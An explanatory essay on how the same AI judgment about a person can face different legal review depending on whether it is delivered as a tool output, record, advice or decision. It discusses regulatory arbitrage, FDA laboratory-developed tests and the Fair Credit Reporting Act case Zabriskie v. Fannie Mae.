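# How AI outputs avoid scrutiny by entering through channels with lighter review

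## The same AI judgment as a tool output, a record, advice or a decision

Banks, hospitals and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draw conclusions about individual people, such as how likely a borrower is to stop repaying, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent. Any such conclusion is an AI judgment, whatever its form. Laws and official policies require review of AI judgments, which here includes testing before use, notice to the person concerned, explanation, correction, appeal and monitoring. How much review a judgment receives often depends on the role in which an organisation delivers it, so the same judgment can be checked strictly in one role and hardly at all in another.

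Suppose an applicant asks a lender for $15,000. A model trained on data about past borrowers uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate a 12% chance that she will default. If the model is accurate, about twelve in every hundred borrowers with that estimate will fail to repay. In what follows, the estimate stays the same and only the lender's use of it changes.

### Four forms

A loan officer opens the application and sees the model's 12% estimate beside the applicant's salary. At this point the estimate is a tool output, and the organisation describes the officer as merely operating software. Nothing has happened to the applicant yet, and the officer may ignore the figure. The description matters because it groups the model with calculators and spreadsheets, which makes the operator answerable for the consequences of using it.

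The software also saves the estimate in the applicant's file. That makes it a record, meaning a judgment in a file, note or report that later readers treat as information about the case. A colleague who handles her credit card request the following year may read "12%" just below her address and assume both are the same kind of fact. By then the applicant may have paid off her car loan, and the file may not show which model made the estimate or when.

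Some records contain a judgment that no reader would recognise as one. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on AI in administration, argues that automated systems for welfare eligibility and fraud-flagging shape a case by how they assemble its file, before any official exercises judgment. The official never sees what the system screens out. The paper therefore proposes that reviewers examine what a system retrieved and left aside, as well as the sources it cited. In the loan case, an AI summary of bank statements that omits a regular second income could hurt the applicant as badly as a poor score, and she would find nothing obvious in the file to dispute.

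Suppose next that the lender sets a cut-off at 10% and the software displays "recommend decline". The estimate is now advice to a person who, at least formally, makes the decision. A 12% risk of default is no reason to refuse or approve a loan until someone decides how much loss the lender will accept, and the model did not make that choice. With a cut-off of 15%, the same estimate would have produced a recommendation to approve. Testing the model's accuracy would not show whether the cut-off was well chosen.

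Finally, the lender may have the software automatically send a refusal to every applicant above the 10% cut-off. A decision is the act that changes someone's treatment, rights or access to something, and here the software makes it. An officer who reads the recommendation and clicks "decline" has also made a decision. Legal tests differ on how much the score must influence the officer before the rules on decisions apply to the score itself.

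The closest official parallel is in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on AI, which lists four kinds of output in its definition of an AI system: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) describes a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, and content as new material such as text or images. A recommendation may put forward a potential decision, such as a candidate to hire, for people to evaluate, while a decision is a fully automated outcome. An output can move from recommendation to decision without any change to the model, because the guidelines count a recommendation as a decision if an organisation applies it automatically.

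The EU list matches the four forms only loosely, because it sorts outputs mainly by what the system generates, while the forms sort them by the role they play when people encounter them. Under the EU list, the 12% estimate is a prediction whether it appears on a screen or is stored in a file. An AI-written summary of the bank statements is content under that list, and it usually serves as a record. The EU's "decision" is also narrower than the one used here, because it excludes the officer's click.

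The AI's judgment on a single application can take all four forms in an afternoon. The officer sees the estimate at two o'clock, the software files it and recommends refusal a minute later, and the officer confirms. The order can also reverse. An automatic refusal leaves the entry "declined" in the file, and next year's model may take that entry as an input. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which form a given rule applies to, and at what moment, than which form the judgment "really" has.

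How the number is classified also changes the legal position of the people involved. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* distinguishes regimes that treat the human overseer as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". The same loan officer is a system operator when the 12% is a tool output and a final decision-maker when it is advice. Goldenfein argues that organisations can use such arrangements to manage accountability and liability, which gives them an interest in how the law classifies the overseer.

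### What makes a review duty apply

A trigger is the fact that makes a review duty apply. If a rule covers automatic loan refusals, its trigger is automation, so a lender that has an officer confirm each refusal may fall outside the rule even if the officer never disagrees with the software. Rules on AI judgments commonly use five kinds of trigger, often in combination.

Many duties depend on intended use, the purpose that a maker states or shows for a product. In the United States, it helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), a federal regulation, defines it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators infer this intent from labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A maker can therefore show an intended use that is missing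 from the label by knowingly offering the product for that purpose. However, if a device already has permission for one use, the maker's mere knowledge that clinicians prescribe it for another does not establish a new intended use. The intended use can also change after sale, for instance when a distributor sells the product for a different purpose and so has to supply new labelling.

EU law has a similar concept called "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, ties it to the use the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This appears to rely more on the provider's own documents than the American test does, although the Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept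 to product safety law and suggests that it may largely determine which companies bear the Act's heavier duties. A firm could sell the same loan model for judging applicants or for forecasting losses across a whole portfolio.

Other triggers depend on the kind of product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software function from the American definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials, lists them: administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer, storage or display of data, and some software that supports clinical decisions. Each exclusion has conditions. For example, software for clinical decisions loses its exclusion if it analyses a medical image. The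 EU has its own definition of "AI system", which, according to the European Commission, does not cover ordinary database software that sorts or filters by fixed criteria. A database that only stores the 12% would seem to fall outside the definition too, even though the number came from a model.

The same recommendation about a drug can carry different regulatory duties depending on whether a doctor or a patient reads it. The American exclusion for clinical decision support covers recommendations to health care professionals, provided the software lets them review the basis for each one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency's existing policies continue to apply to software that meets the definition of a device, including software for patients or caregivers.

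Of the triggers for review, influence on a decision comes closest to the effect on the person. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for US federal agencies, uses it in a memorandum on agencies' own AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on access to credit, among other things. AI can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision. The Cures Act also refers to influence, but its test is the maker's intent: the software must not be meant to have professionals "rely primarily" on its recommendations. How much the AI judgment actually changes people's decisions may be quite different from what the maker intended.

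OMB's memorandum recognises that risks can arise whether AI informs a decision, partly automates it or fully automates it, and whether or not the people involved know how far it influenced them. However, the minimum safeguards apply only when the AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision. If the applicant had gone to a federal loan programme that automatically refused people at 10%, the estimate would plainly qualify. If an officer had weighed it alongside twenty other figures, whether it qualified would depend on how the agency described the officer's reasoning, and perhaps on whether anyone had checked that description.

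The remaining trigger is how an organisation obtained the AI. A companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets conditions for AI that agencies acquire or that others acquire on their behalf. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by choice. An agency that bought the loan model as a specialised system would have to follow the memorandum. If a contractor preparing loan files chose to run its own model, the conditions would generally not apply, even though a similar number might end up in the file.

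A judgment comes into use through a channel, which is a legal or administrative route with some amount of review. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a channel or form because it carries less review, while the effect stays largely the same. Often, though, the amount of review differs because the rules are meant to protect different things.

### What the rules are for

Medical device review protects patients from products that injure them or do not work. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), describes the agency's task as assessing the "safety and effectiveness" of a device function. The requirements for devices can include clearance or approval before sale, because a patient who receives the wrong treatment after a faulty reading may not recover, even if the error is later corrected.

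Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to govern the companies that assemble information about consumers for lenders, employers, landlords and others. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide from the privacy organisation EPIC, describes a credit report as a record of how a person has borrowed and repaid. The statute's purpose clause, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and statement of purpose*, calls for procedures that are fair to the consumer regarding the confidentiality, accuracy, relevancy and proper use of the information. Congress also found that inaccurate reports impair the efficiency of the banking system. A lender may still refuse an applicant whose file is accurate.

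Public purchasing rules protect the proper use of public money and, through it, of public power. The FAR's *Statement of guiding principles for the Federal Acquisition System* (2026), from the US government's main purchasing code, sets the aim of delivering the best value on time while keeping the public's trust and fulfilling public policy objectives. It calls for integrity, fairness and openness, and also for low administrative costs and as much use of commercial products as possible. Those aims can conflict when the product is a model that helps decide who receives a benefit. The OMB memoranda add duties specific to AI, including attention to privacy and civil rights, because the people an agency's software affects have no say in its purchase.

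A judgment's absence from one body of rules is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that it has escaped scrutiny it needs. A hospital billing model that predicts late payment poses no clinical danger, so it doesn't need medical device review. It may still treat patients unfairly, but that is a matter for credit, consumer or discrimination law.

### Review before use and review of a single case

Rules also differ in when they require review. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), an analysis of AI legislation, lists whether to prevent harms or respond to them among the design questions that recur whatever the harm. For AI judgments about people, this is largely a choice between examining a system across many cases before it is used and examining one person's case afterwards.

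The EU's AI Act relies heavily on the early check. Providers of high-risk systems must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use high-risk systems to evaluate creditworthiness must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they begin, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed date for high-risk systems of this type, so a European lender with the 12% model does not face these duties yet. The Act also provides for monitoring after sale, in which providers collect experience from use to find faults, but this monitoring concerns the system as a whole and does not give individuals a new review of a refusal.

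OMB requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in the AI's development must examine the assessment. Agencies must also give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

The loan example shows why neither check can replace the other. Before use, a tester can gather past borrowers to whom the model assigned a risk of about 12% and count how many defaulted. If 25 in 100 did, the model understates the risk. This test would not reveal that the applicant's file contains a debt belonging to someone else with her name. A reviewer of her case could find the debt, remove it and perhaps see the estimate fall to 6%. But the reviewer could learn almost nothing from her case about whether the model is accurate. Even if she had received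 the loan and repaid every instalment, the 12% could still have been right, since 88 in 100 borrowers with that risk repay.

Another weakness of reviewing single cases is that somebody has to ask for the review. An applicant who is refused knows it and can demand a reason. If the 12% only sits in her file, or appears on an officer's screen and leads the officer to offer a slightly higher interest rate, she may never learn that there was a judgment to contest.

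## When choosing the lighter review counts as regulatory arbitrage

Whether the loan applicant has a decision to contest depends partly on how the lender arranges its software and staff. If the lender had staff click to confirm each refusal in order to escape a rule on automatic refusals, and went on refusing the same people, legal scholars would call it regulatory arbitrage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, reports "scant agreement" on the term's scope and warns against applying it to all legal avoidance, because such broad use encourages the belief that regulation never works.

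### A four-part test

Discussions of regulatory arbitrage usually start with a 2010 article by the tax scholar Victor Fleischer. Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties who exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" by restructuring the deal to reduce regulatory costs without changing its economics much. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts Fleischer's example of a company whose business is the same wherever it incorporates. Tax aside, it would do best to incorporate in Delaware, but it chooses Bermuda for the lower tax.

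Moving to Bermuda exploits a difference between two jurisdictions. With AI judgments, the difference is more often in how a single country's law treats the forms a judgment can take, and a party gains by fitting its activity into another legal category. Pollman cites the internet radio company Pandora, which bought a terrestrial radio station to count as a mixed-use company and owe less in music royalties. The statute did not expressly forbid this, but its drafters had not anticipated an internet company buying a station for that reason.

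For AI judgments, Fleischer's definition translates into four conditions. A case of regulatory arbitrage meets all of them:

- The judgment is the same, in that the system would reach the same conclusion about the same person under either form.
- The effect is much the same, so people end up with much the same treatment, rights or access.
- The review differs, because one form carries checks that the other lacks or weakens.
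- Some party could choose the form, usually the maker, the seller or the organisation that uses the system.

Suppose the lender's software automatically refused 300 of last year's 1,000 applicants. This year an officer has to confirm each refusal, and the lender turns down 297 of 1,000 similar applicants. The officer's confirmation takes the lender outside the rule on automatic refusals but changes almost nothing for applicants. If the officers had instead approved 80 of the 300, the effect would no longer be much the same. No exact number separates the two cases, and Fleischer's wording, under which changes must not "unduly" alter the deal, is no more precise. But comparing outcomes for applicants is more informative than reading the officers' job descriptions.

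The four conditions leave out motive because outsiders can rarely observe it. Motive still matters, since a lender might have added officers only because customers disliked dealing with a machine. A case that meets all four conditions therefore shows that the lender had an opportunity to get lighter review, but not that it took the opportunity on purpose. Timing is often the best available evidence of intent. Pollman describes how Facebook changed its terms before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The change moved responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its US headquarters, where privacy law was less strict.

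### Cases that look similar

A gap in the law can exist without anyone using it, but arbitrage requires someone to take advantage of it. American copyright law exempted coin-operated machines, an exception meant for penny arcades, and the arbitrage began only when jukebox makers took advantage of it in the 1920s. Similarly, a bank whose officers have always confirmed refusals does not engage in arbitrage when a new rule happens to cover only automatic refusals.

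Unlike fraud, which depends on false facts, arbitrage can work with every fact disclosed. A lender that truthfully reports its confirmation clicks may be engaging in arbitrage, but it misleads the regulator if it says officers study every file when they spend four seconds on each. Pollman describes both open and hidden conduct by the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber publicly took the position that its drivers were not employees, which was an unsettled legal question. It also built a tool called Greyball, which showed a fake version of its app to people it suspected of being investigators.

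The line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion is sometimes unclear even to people whose transactions fall close to it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that scholars should stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and should consider, among other things, whether the people involved reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the favourable treatment.

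Lighter review can also be proportionate. *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) argues that it is not necessarily a problem in itself when a party obtains seemingly inconsistent classifications under different sets of rules, such as "debt" for tax and "equity" for financial regulation. For AI judgments, lighter review is proportionate when the reason for it holds for the actual use. A lender that uses its 12% estimates only to forecast total losses has a good claim to lighter review, because no applicant's loan depends on them. That reason no longer applies if branch staff start looking up the forecasts when they decide applications.

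A redesign that lowers the risk is different, because it changes the effect. Suppose the lender drops its cut-off and gives officers the bank statements, enough time to read them and authority to approve loans. If many applicants who would previously have been refused then receive loans and repay them, the lender has escaped the rule on automatic refusals by removing much of the reason for it, and regulators should usually welcome that.

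### Why sharp thresholds invite it

In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) uses "notch" for a point where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden jump in the tax someone owes. One example is the Saver's Credit, an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in savings, for a maximum credit of $1,000. At $30,001 the rate was 20% and the maximum was $400, so the extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

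Notches can also depend on a characteristic, such as whether a vehicle counts as a car. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. Indonesia's favourable treatment of motorcycles led to a three-wheeled one with benches for up to eight passengers. Most triggers for AI review are notches of this kind, such as whether software refuses or recommends, or whether a doctor or a patient reads the output. Crossing the line removes a whole set of duties at once, so a maker whose product is already close to it gains a lot from a small change.

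The alteration may even be an improvement, which makes such cases hard to judge. Under the US tax on cars with poor fuel economy, a carmaker that raised a model's rating by a tenth of a mile per gallon saved about $800 per car on average if the change took the model past one of the tax's steps, and nothing otherwise. Slemrod reports that ratings bunched on the low-tax side of the steps, and that the adjustments cost more than they were worth to society. The cars burned slightly less fuel, but the tax saving was out of proportion to that benefit.

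Not everyone near a notch responds to it. Slemrod describes work by Kleven and Waseem on Pakistan's income tax, which found that many wage earners stayed at incomes where earning slightly less would have left them with more money after tax. The self-employed responded more, probably because they had more control over their reported income. The same is likely true of AI, because a company that writes its own labels and designs its own screens can move a product across a regulatory line much more easily than a hospital that buys the finished product.

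Outside tax, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson found a similar pattern among American financial advisers, many of whom can choose between federal and state insurance regulation. They identified thousands of advisers who had committed serious misconduct and left the federal system but kept advising investors, often with state insurance licences. Some may have had little choice about leaving, but the channel with lighter review was still open to them.

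Moving a line does not remove the problem. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, observes that tax lines typically divide a continuous range of transactions between two clear cases. Wherever the line falls, the transactions on either side are close substitutes, and people switch from one to the other. Some lines are much easier to cross than others. American tax officials once separated corporations from partnerships with a four-factor test, whose factors included centralised management and unlimited life. Firms could manipulate the factors at will. For example, a firm could avoid "unlimited life" by providing that a member's death would dissolve it, while the members agreed not to let that happen.

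The regulations that replaced this test made a firm's tax treatment depend, roughly, on whether investors can trade its shares publicly. Firms value public trading, so fewer will give it up just to save tax. In the loan example, a confirmation click is like one of the old four factors, since it takes seconds to add. The refusal is more like public trading, because a lender cannot stop refusing risky applicants without giving up the purpose of the model.

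Weisbach's argument applies only partly to review duties. Weisbach regards many tax lines as "meaningless distinctions", with no underlying purpose to determine where they belong, and would therefore place them where they do the least economic damage. Review duties usually have a purpose, such as protecting patients, and a line that firms find hard to cross is of little use if it sorts cases wrongly. Rule-makers can also soften the jump in duties at a line with graduated duties or anti-avoidance rules. Sharp lines persist partly because they are cheap to administer, and Slemrod notes that they confine disputes to cases near the line.

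### When changing the form pays

Fleischer's condition for rational arbitrage, as Pollman quotes it, is that the regulatory savings outweigh the increase in transaction costs. With the risk of a penalty added, a change of form pays when:

*cost of heavy review − cost of light review > cost of reshaping the product + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)*

Suppose heavy review costs a maker $2m and light review costs $0.1m. Reshaping the product costs $0.2m, and a 5% chance of a $10m penalty gives an expected penalty of $0.5m. These figures and the two variations in the table are invented.

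| Invented case | Saved on review | Reshaping plus expected penalty | Result for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1.9m | $0.7m | Gains $1.2m |
| Chance of penalty rises to 20% | $1.9m | $2.2m | Loses $0.3m |
| Light review costs $1.5m | $0.5m | $0.7m | Loses $0.2m |

If the other starting figures stay the same, the maker breaks even when the chance of a penalty is 17% or when light review costs $1.3m. Regulators could also remove the incentive to avoid heavy review by cutting its cost below $0.8m.

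Competition does not close the cost gap between the two routes. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy a good where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which pushes the two prices together. Partnoy points out that this does not happen in regulatory arbitrage, because trading cannot change the cost that a rule imposes. Even if a hundred makers took the lighter route, the next one would still save $1.9m, until somebody changed the rules or their enforcement.

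The condition leaves out delay, which can matter more than fees. If heavy review also kept a product off the market for two years, and the product would have earned $1m a year, the maker would save $3.9m by avoiding that review. Changing the form would then be profitable even with a 20% chance of the penalty.

Concern for reputation can discourage regulatory arbitrage. Transport for London refused Uber a new licence in 2017, citing Greyball as one of its reasons. Uber won an appeal the following year after agreeing to more oversight, but its new licence was shorter than normal. Pollman treats this as a loss of "social license", meaning public acceptance of a business, and notes that the need for acceptance constrains companies only if people know about their conduct. It would probably constrain makers of diagnostic software less, because few patients would notice a change in the software's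 stated purpose.

Honest uncertainty about the law is harder to account for. The chance of a penalty depends on how likely an authority is to act and how likely a court is to agree with it, and a careful firm may be unable to estimate either. Two firms with identical figures can also deserve different judgments if one believed that the lighter rules applied and the other expected to be caught eventually. The condition also leaves out harm to the people the AI judges, except where that harm leads to penalties or damages the maker's reputation.

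### A diagnostic algorithm as a device and as a laboratory service

Medical tests are a hard case for the definition. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA's Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court* describes a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, creates and uses. Doctors send in specimens and receive results, and the laboratory generally does not sell the test to other laboratories. A company with a diagnostic algorithm and its own laboratory can therefore offer the algorithm's output as a service. It can also seek permission to sell the algorithm as a medical device.

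The FDA considered laboratory-developed tests to be devices, but for years it had a policy of "enforcement discretion" towards them. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased out this leniency over four years, according to *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (Gonzalez, 2025). Gonzalez's law firm represented some of the rule's challengers. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal district court in Texas, vacated the entire rule. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) reports that he found no statutory authority for the FDA to regulate these tests as devices. His opinion, quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*, refers to "laboratory-developed test services", so the legal difference rests largely on whether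 a company provides a service or sells a product.

For a company whose test qualifies, the ruling greatly reduced the expected penalty for going without FDA review. If that penalty fell to zero in the invented example, the lighter route would cost $0.2m beyond its own review fees, instead of $0.7m. But the judge decided what the statute allows, not whether patients face the same risks under both routes.

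At least two AI products have used both FDA review and the laboratory-developed test route. One is KidneyIntelX, which assesses the risk of declining kidney function in adults with type 2 diabetes and early kidney disease. Its maker, Renalytix, submitted it to the FDA in August 2020 and launched it a month later as a laboratory-developed test, according to Fierce Biotech's *Renalytix scores long-awaited FDA de novo nod for AI-powered kidney disease test*. The FDA authorised it in 2023. Patient Care Online's *FDA Awards De Novo Marketing Authorization for KidneyIntelX.dkd* reports that by then doctors had received results for about 10,000 US patients through the laboratory route. That route also involved some review. Renalytix obtained a state laboratory permit before the launch, according to Mount Sinai's *RenalytixAI Receives Approval From New York State to Offer Kidney Test*.

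KidneyIntelX comes close to meeting all four conditions. Renalytix gave the authorised version a separate name, so the two versions may differ in detail, but both give doctors a judgment about a patient's kidney disease. The two versions faced different reviews, and Renalytix could choose between them. Its motive is less clear, because it had already applied for the heavier review when it launched, and the laboratory route seems mainly to have spared it the wait. Avoiding the wait still fits the definition, since Renalytix could start selling only because that route did not require FDA clearance. But the case is mild, because the company did not hide what it was doing and had a reason to want the heavier review as well, since it expected FDA authorisation to bring wider adoption and insurance coverage.

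The other product, ArteraAI Prostate, estimates the ten-year risk that a patient's prostate cancer will spread or prove fatal. The FDA received the application in November 2024 and placed the software in class II, with special controls. Its maker, Artera, was already selling a laboratory-developed test based on the same AI platform. Artera runs that test in its own laboratory, whereas pathologists elsewhere can use ArteraAI Prostate. Other laboratories have different staff and scanners, and the FDA authorisation includes a plan for Artera to add scanners after validating them. These differences are a good reason to review the device more heavily than the test, even if the algorithm is the same.

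The two products also have different stated uses. The FDA authorised the device for prognosis, meaning how the disease is likely to develop. Artera describes the laboratory test as both prognostic and predictive, and a predictive test also estimates whether a patient will benefit from a particular treatment. The prediction bears more directly on what a doctor prescribes, yet it reaches patients through the route without FDA review. It does not meet the four-part test because it is a different judgment from the one the FDA authorised, and there is no evidence that Artera divided its claims to avoid review. A company that deliberately divided its claims for that purpose would also fall outside the test, although its patients would have more reason to want the heavier review.

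## Tool outputs: scores under US credit-reporting and bank model rules

A company with a diagnostic algorithm can avoid FDA review by offering a laboratory service instead of selling a product. Under US credit-reporting law, selling a product can instead be the more lightly regulated option. A firm that sends lenders or employers reports on people has many duties to those people, but a firm that sells lenders or employers software for the same analysis may have none, even if the loan officer or recruiter sees the same score.

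### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to "consumer reports" and defines them partly by who makes them. Under the definitions quoted in the federal appeals court decision *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (9th Cir. 2019), a consumer report is a communication of information by a "consumer reporting agency" that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected, at least in part, to help establish the person's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or certain other things.

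The definition sets a low threshold for influence, since a score only has to be "a factor" in a decision, whereas OMB's safeguards for federal agencies apply when an AI output is "a principal basis" for one. The definition also doesn't distinguish a fact, such as an unpaid bill, from a prediction, such as a 12% risk of default. Disputes are therefore often about whether the firm behind the score is a consumer reporting agency.

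A consumer reporting agency must work for fees or dues, or on a cooperative non-profit basis. It must also regularly assemble or evaluate information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". This purpose requirement leaves most in-house models outside the Act. The lender in the loan example estimated the 12% for its own use, so it was not acting as a consumer reporting agency. If it had bought the same estimate from an outside firm that scores borrowers, the estimate would probably have been a consumer report.

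Inside Class Actions (2022) describes a case about The Retail Equation, a company that gave retailers risk scores for their customers. Although the company described itself as a consumer reporting agency, the court held that its scores were not consumer reports because they had no bearing on the shoppers' eligibility for credit.

Once the Act applies, its duties run from before the report exists until after the decision. Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, list most of them as part of a lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold AI. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that advises employers, adds the notice that follows a refusal. For a job applicant, the main steps are:

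| Stage | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Tell the applicant in a separate document that the employer will obtain a report, and get her permission | Employer |
| Before the report | Obtain the employer's certification that it is following the rules | Agency |
| Making the report | Use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", and omit most adverse items over seven years old | Agency |
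| Before a refusal | Give the applicant a copy of the report and warn her of the likely refusal | Employer |
| After a refusal | Notify her that the employer acted on information in the report | Employer |
| When she asks | Show her the information and its sources, investigate what she disputes and correct errors | Agency |

To get a credit report, a lender needs a purpose that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows, but it does not need a separate permission document. If it refuses an applicant because of the report, it must notify them. A firm that wilfully breaks the rules can owe each affected person $100 to $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages.

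Most of these steps help one person find and correct an error in one file. None clearly requires anyone to test whether a score predicts well before it is used, although a court might read the accuracy duty to require this.

### The software-seller defence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act, said in 2011 guidance that a company is not a consumer reporting agency if it sells software that customers use to process credit reports. The customer is "assembling or evaluating" the information, and the seller is not. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet's maker does not become a credit bureau when a bank uses the spreadsheet to work out debt ratios.

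The defence can take an AI judgment outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The software's seller is exempt because it does not assemble or evaluate the data, and the customer is exempt because it uses the result only for its own decisions. An applicant could still dispute the credit report that went into the software. But if the software misread a correct report, there might be nobody with a duty to show her the result or fix it.

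The guidance drew on a 1997 letter in which FTC staff assumed that the seller would have no further connection to the information. That assumption fits a program that a bank installs on its own computers better than it fits a service that runs on the maker's servers, fetches data at the customer's request and returns a finished score, which is roughly how the software in *Zabriskie* worked.

### Fannie Mae's underwriting software

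Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its Selling Guide sets out which loans it will buy. Lenders can apply the guide by hand or use Desktop Underwriter, software they license from Fannie Mae. The lender enters details of the borrower and the property, and can pay credit bureaus to send the borrower's credit report straight into the program. Without involving anyone at Fannie Mae, the program then produces DU Findings, a document on whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan.

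Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold a home in April 2008 in a short sale, meaning that it sold for less than they owed and their creditor accepted the smaller sum. Fannie Mae would not buy a new loan to a borrower for two years after a short sale, or for seven years after a foreclosure. The couple waited more than two years and then tried to refinance their current mortgage. Lenders generated eight DU Findings on them, three of which wrongly reported a foreclosure within the past seven years. Two lenders refused them, although Kristin Zabriskie had explained that it was a short sale, and the couple could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013.

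Judge Robert Lasnik, who dissented, traced the error to a single rule in the program. Credit bureaus used payment codes inconsistently, and no code existed for a short sale. Fannie Mae had nevertheless programmed Desktop Underwriter to report a foreclosure, or a close equivalent, whenever a credit report contained code 9, even when remarks in the same report described a short sale.

The trial court held that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the couple $30,000, and the court added about $721,000 in legal fees and costs. The Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1, so the couple received nothing.

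In its original opinion of January 2019, summarised in Justia's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the appeals court held that Fannie Mae did not regularly assemble or evaluate consumer information and that it lacked the required purpose. In October the court amended its opinion, keeping only the reasoning about purpose and assuming, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information. *Zabriskie* therefore does not establish the software-seller defence, even though Fannie Mae won.

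Judge Clifford Wallace, writing for the majority, read "purpose" as intent. Fannie Mae supplied the software for the same reason it published the Selling Guide, to tell lenders which loans it would buy. The Zabriskies asked the court to look at the end result, because some lenders would inevitably use the findings to decide whether to lend at all. Earlier Ninth Circuit cases had interpreted "purpose" that way. Wallace answered that those cases concerned the purpose of a process (a grazing-permit proceeding and the force-feeding of birds), while the Act's definition concerns a "person", who can have intentions.

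The majority also found that the duties of a consumer reporting agency did not suit Fannie Mae. Such an agency must disclose files to consumers and provide trained staff to explain them, but Congress designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers. The Act's section on credit scores also seemed to distinguish Fannie Mae from consumer reporting agencies. Lasnik replied that Congress had expressly excluded Fannie Mae from that section, which suggested that the rest of the Act could apply to it.

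Lasnik's best evidence about purpose was the set of recommendations Desktop Underwriter could return: "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" or "Refer with Caution". If Fannie Mae had only wanted to say whether it would buy a loan, two answers would have been enough. "Approve/Ineligible" meant that the risk was acceptable although Fannie Mae would not buy the loan, which is useful mainly to a lender deciding whether to make the loan. The majority did not address this point. Lasnik added that the findings were usually five or six pages long and detailed credit history, income and risk factors, and that most lenders refused a borrower after a "Refer with Caution".

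The dissent also addressed the question the majority had left open. Fannie Mae had compared its software to a tool in the lender's hands. Lasnik called the description of Fannie Mae as a software provider "a smokescreen". Under its own subscription agreement, Fannie Mae was the "Licensee's agent" and obtained and evaluated the credit data itself. The work took place on its network, the credit bureaus paid it $1 for each report, and lenders could not reproduce the results from the Selling Guide. In Lasnik's version of the analogy, the customer names a gap to measure, and Fannie Mae points the laser, records the distance and sends a report with a recommendation.

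The majority and Lasnik also disagreed about whether the software had added anything. The majority said the findings contained no new information about the borrower, because the foreclosure message only reflected a code that a credit bureau had supplied. Lasnik pointed out that no report sent to the program had mentioned a foreclosure. The majority's view would have odd results if courts extended it to AI. Every score comes from data that somebody supplied, so even a model that turned an ordinary bank statement into "likely to default" would count as adding no new information.

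Lasnik's dissent also depended on the form of the output. He accepted that the couple would probably have had no claim if Fannie Mae had only recommended whether to buy the loan. In his view, the Act applied because Fannie Mae had stated that they had a foreclosure. A bare "Refer with Caution" based on the same mistake could have kept them from getting the same mortgage. On this view, a company that explains its output takes on duties it could avoid by giving only a verdict, even though the explanation is what lets a borrower discover the error.

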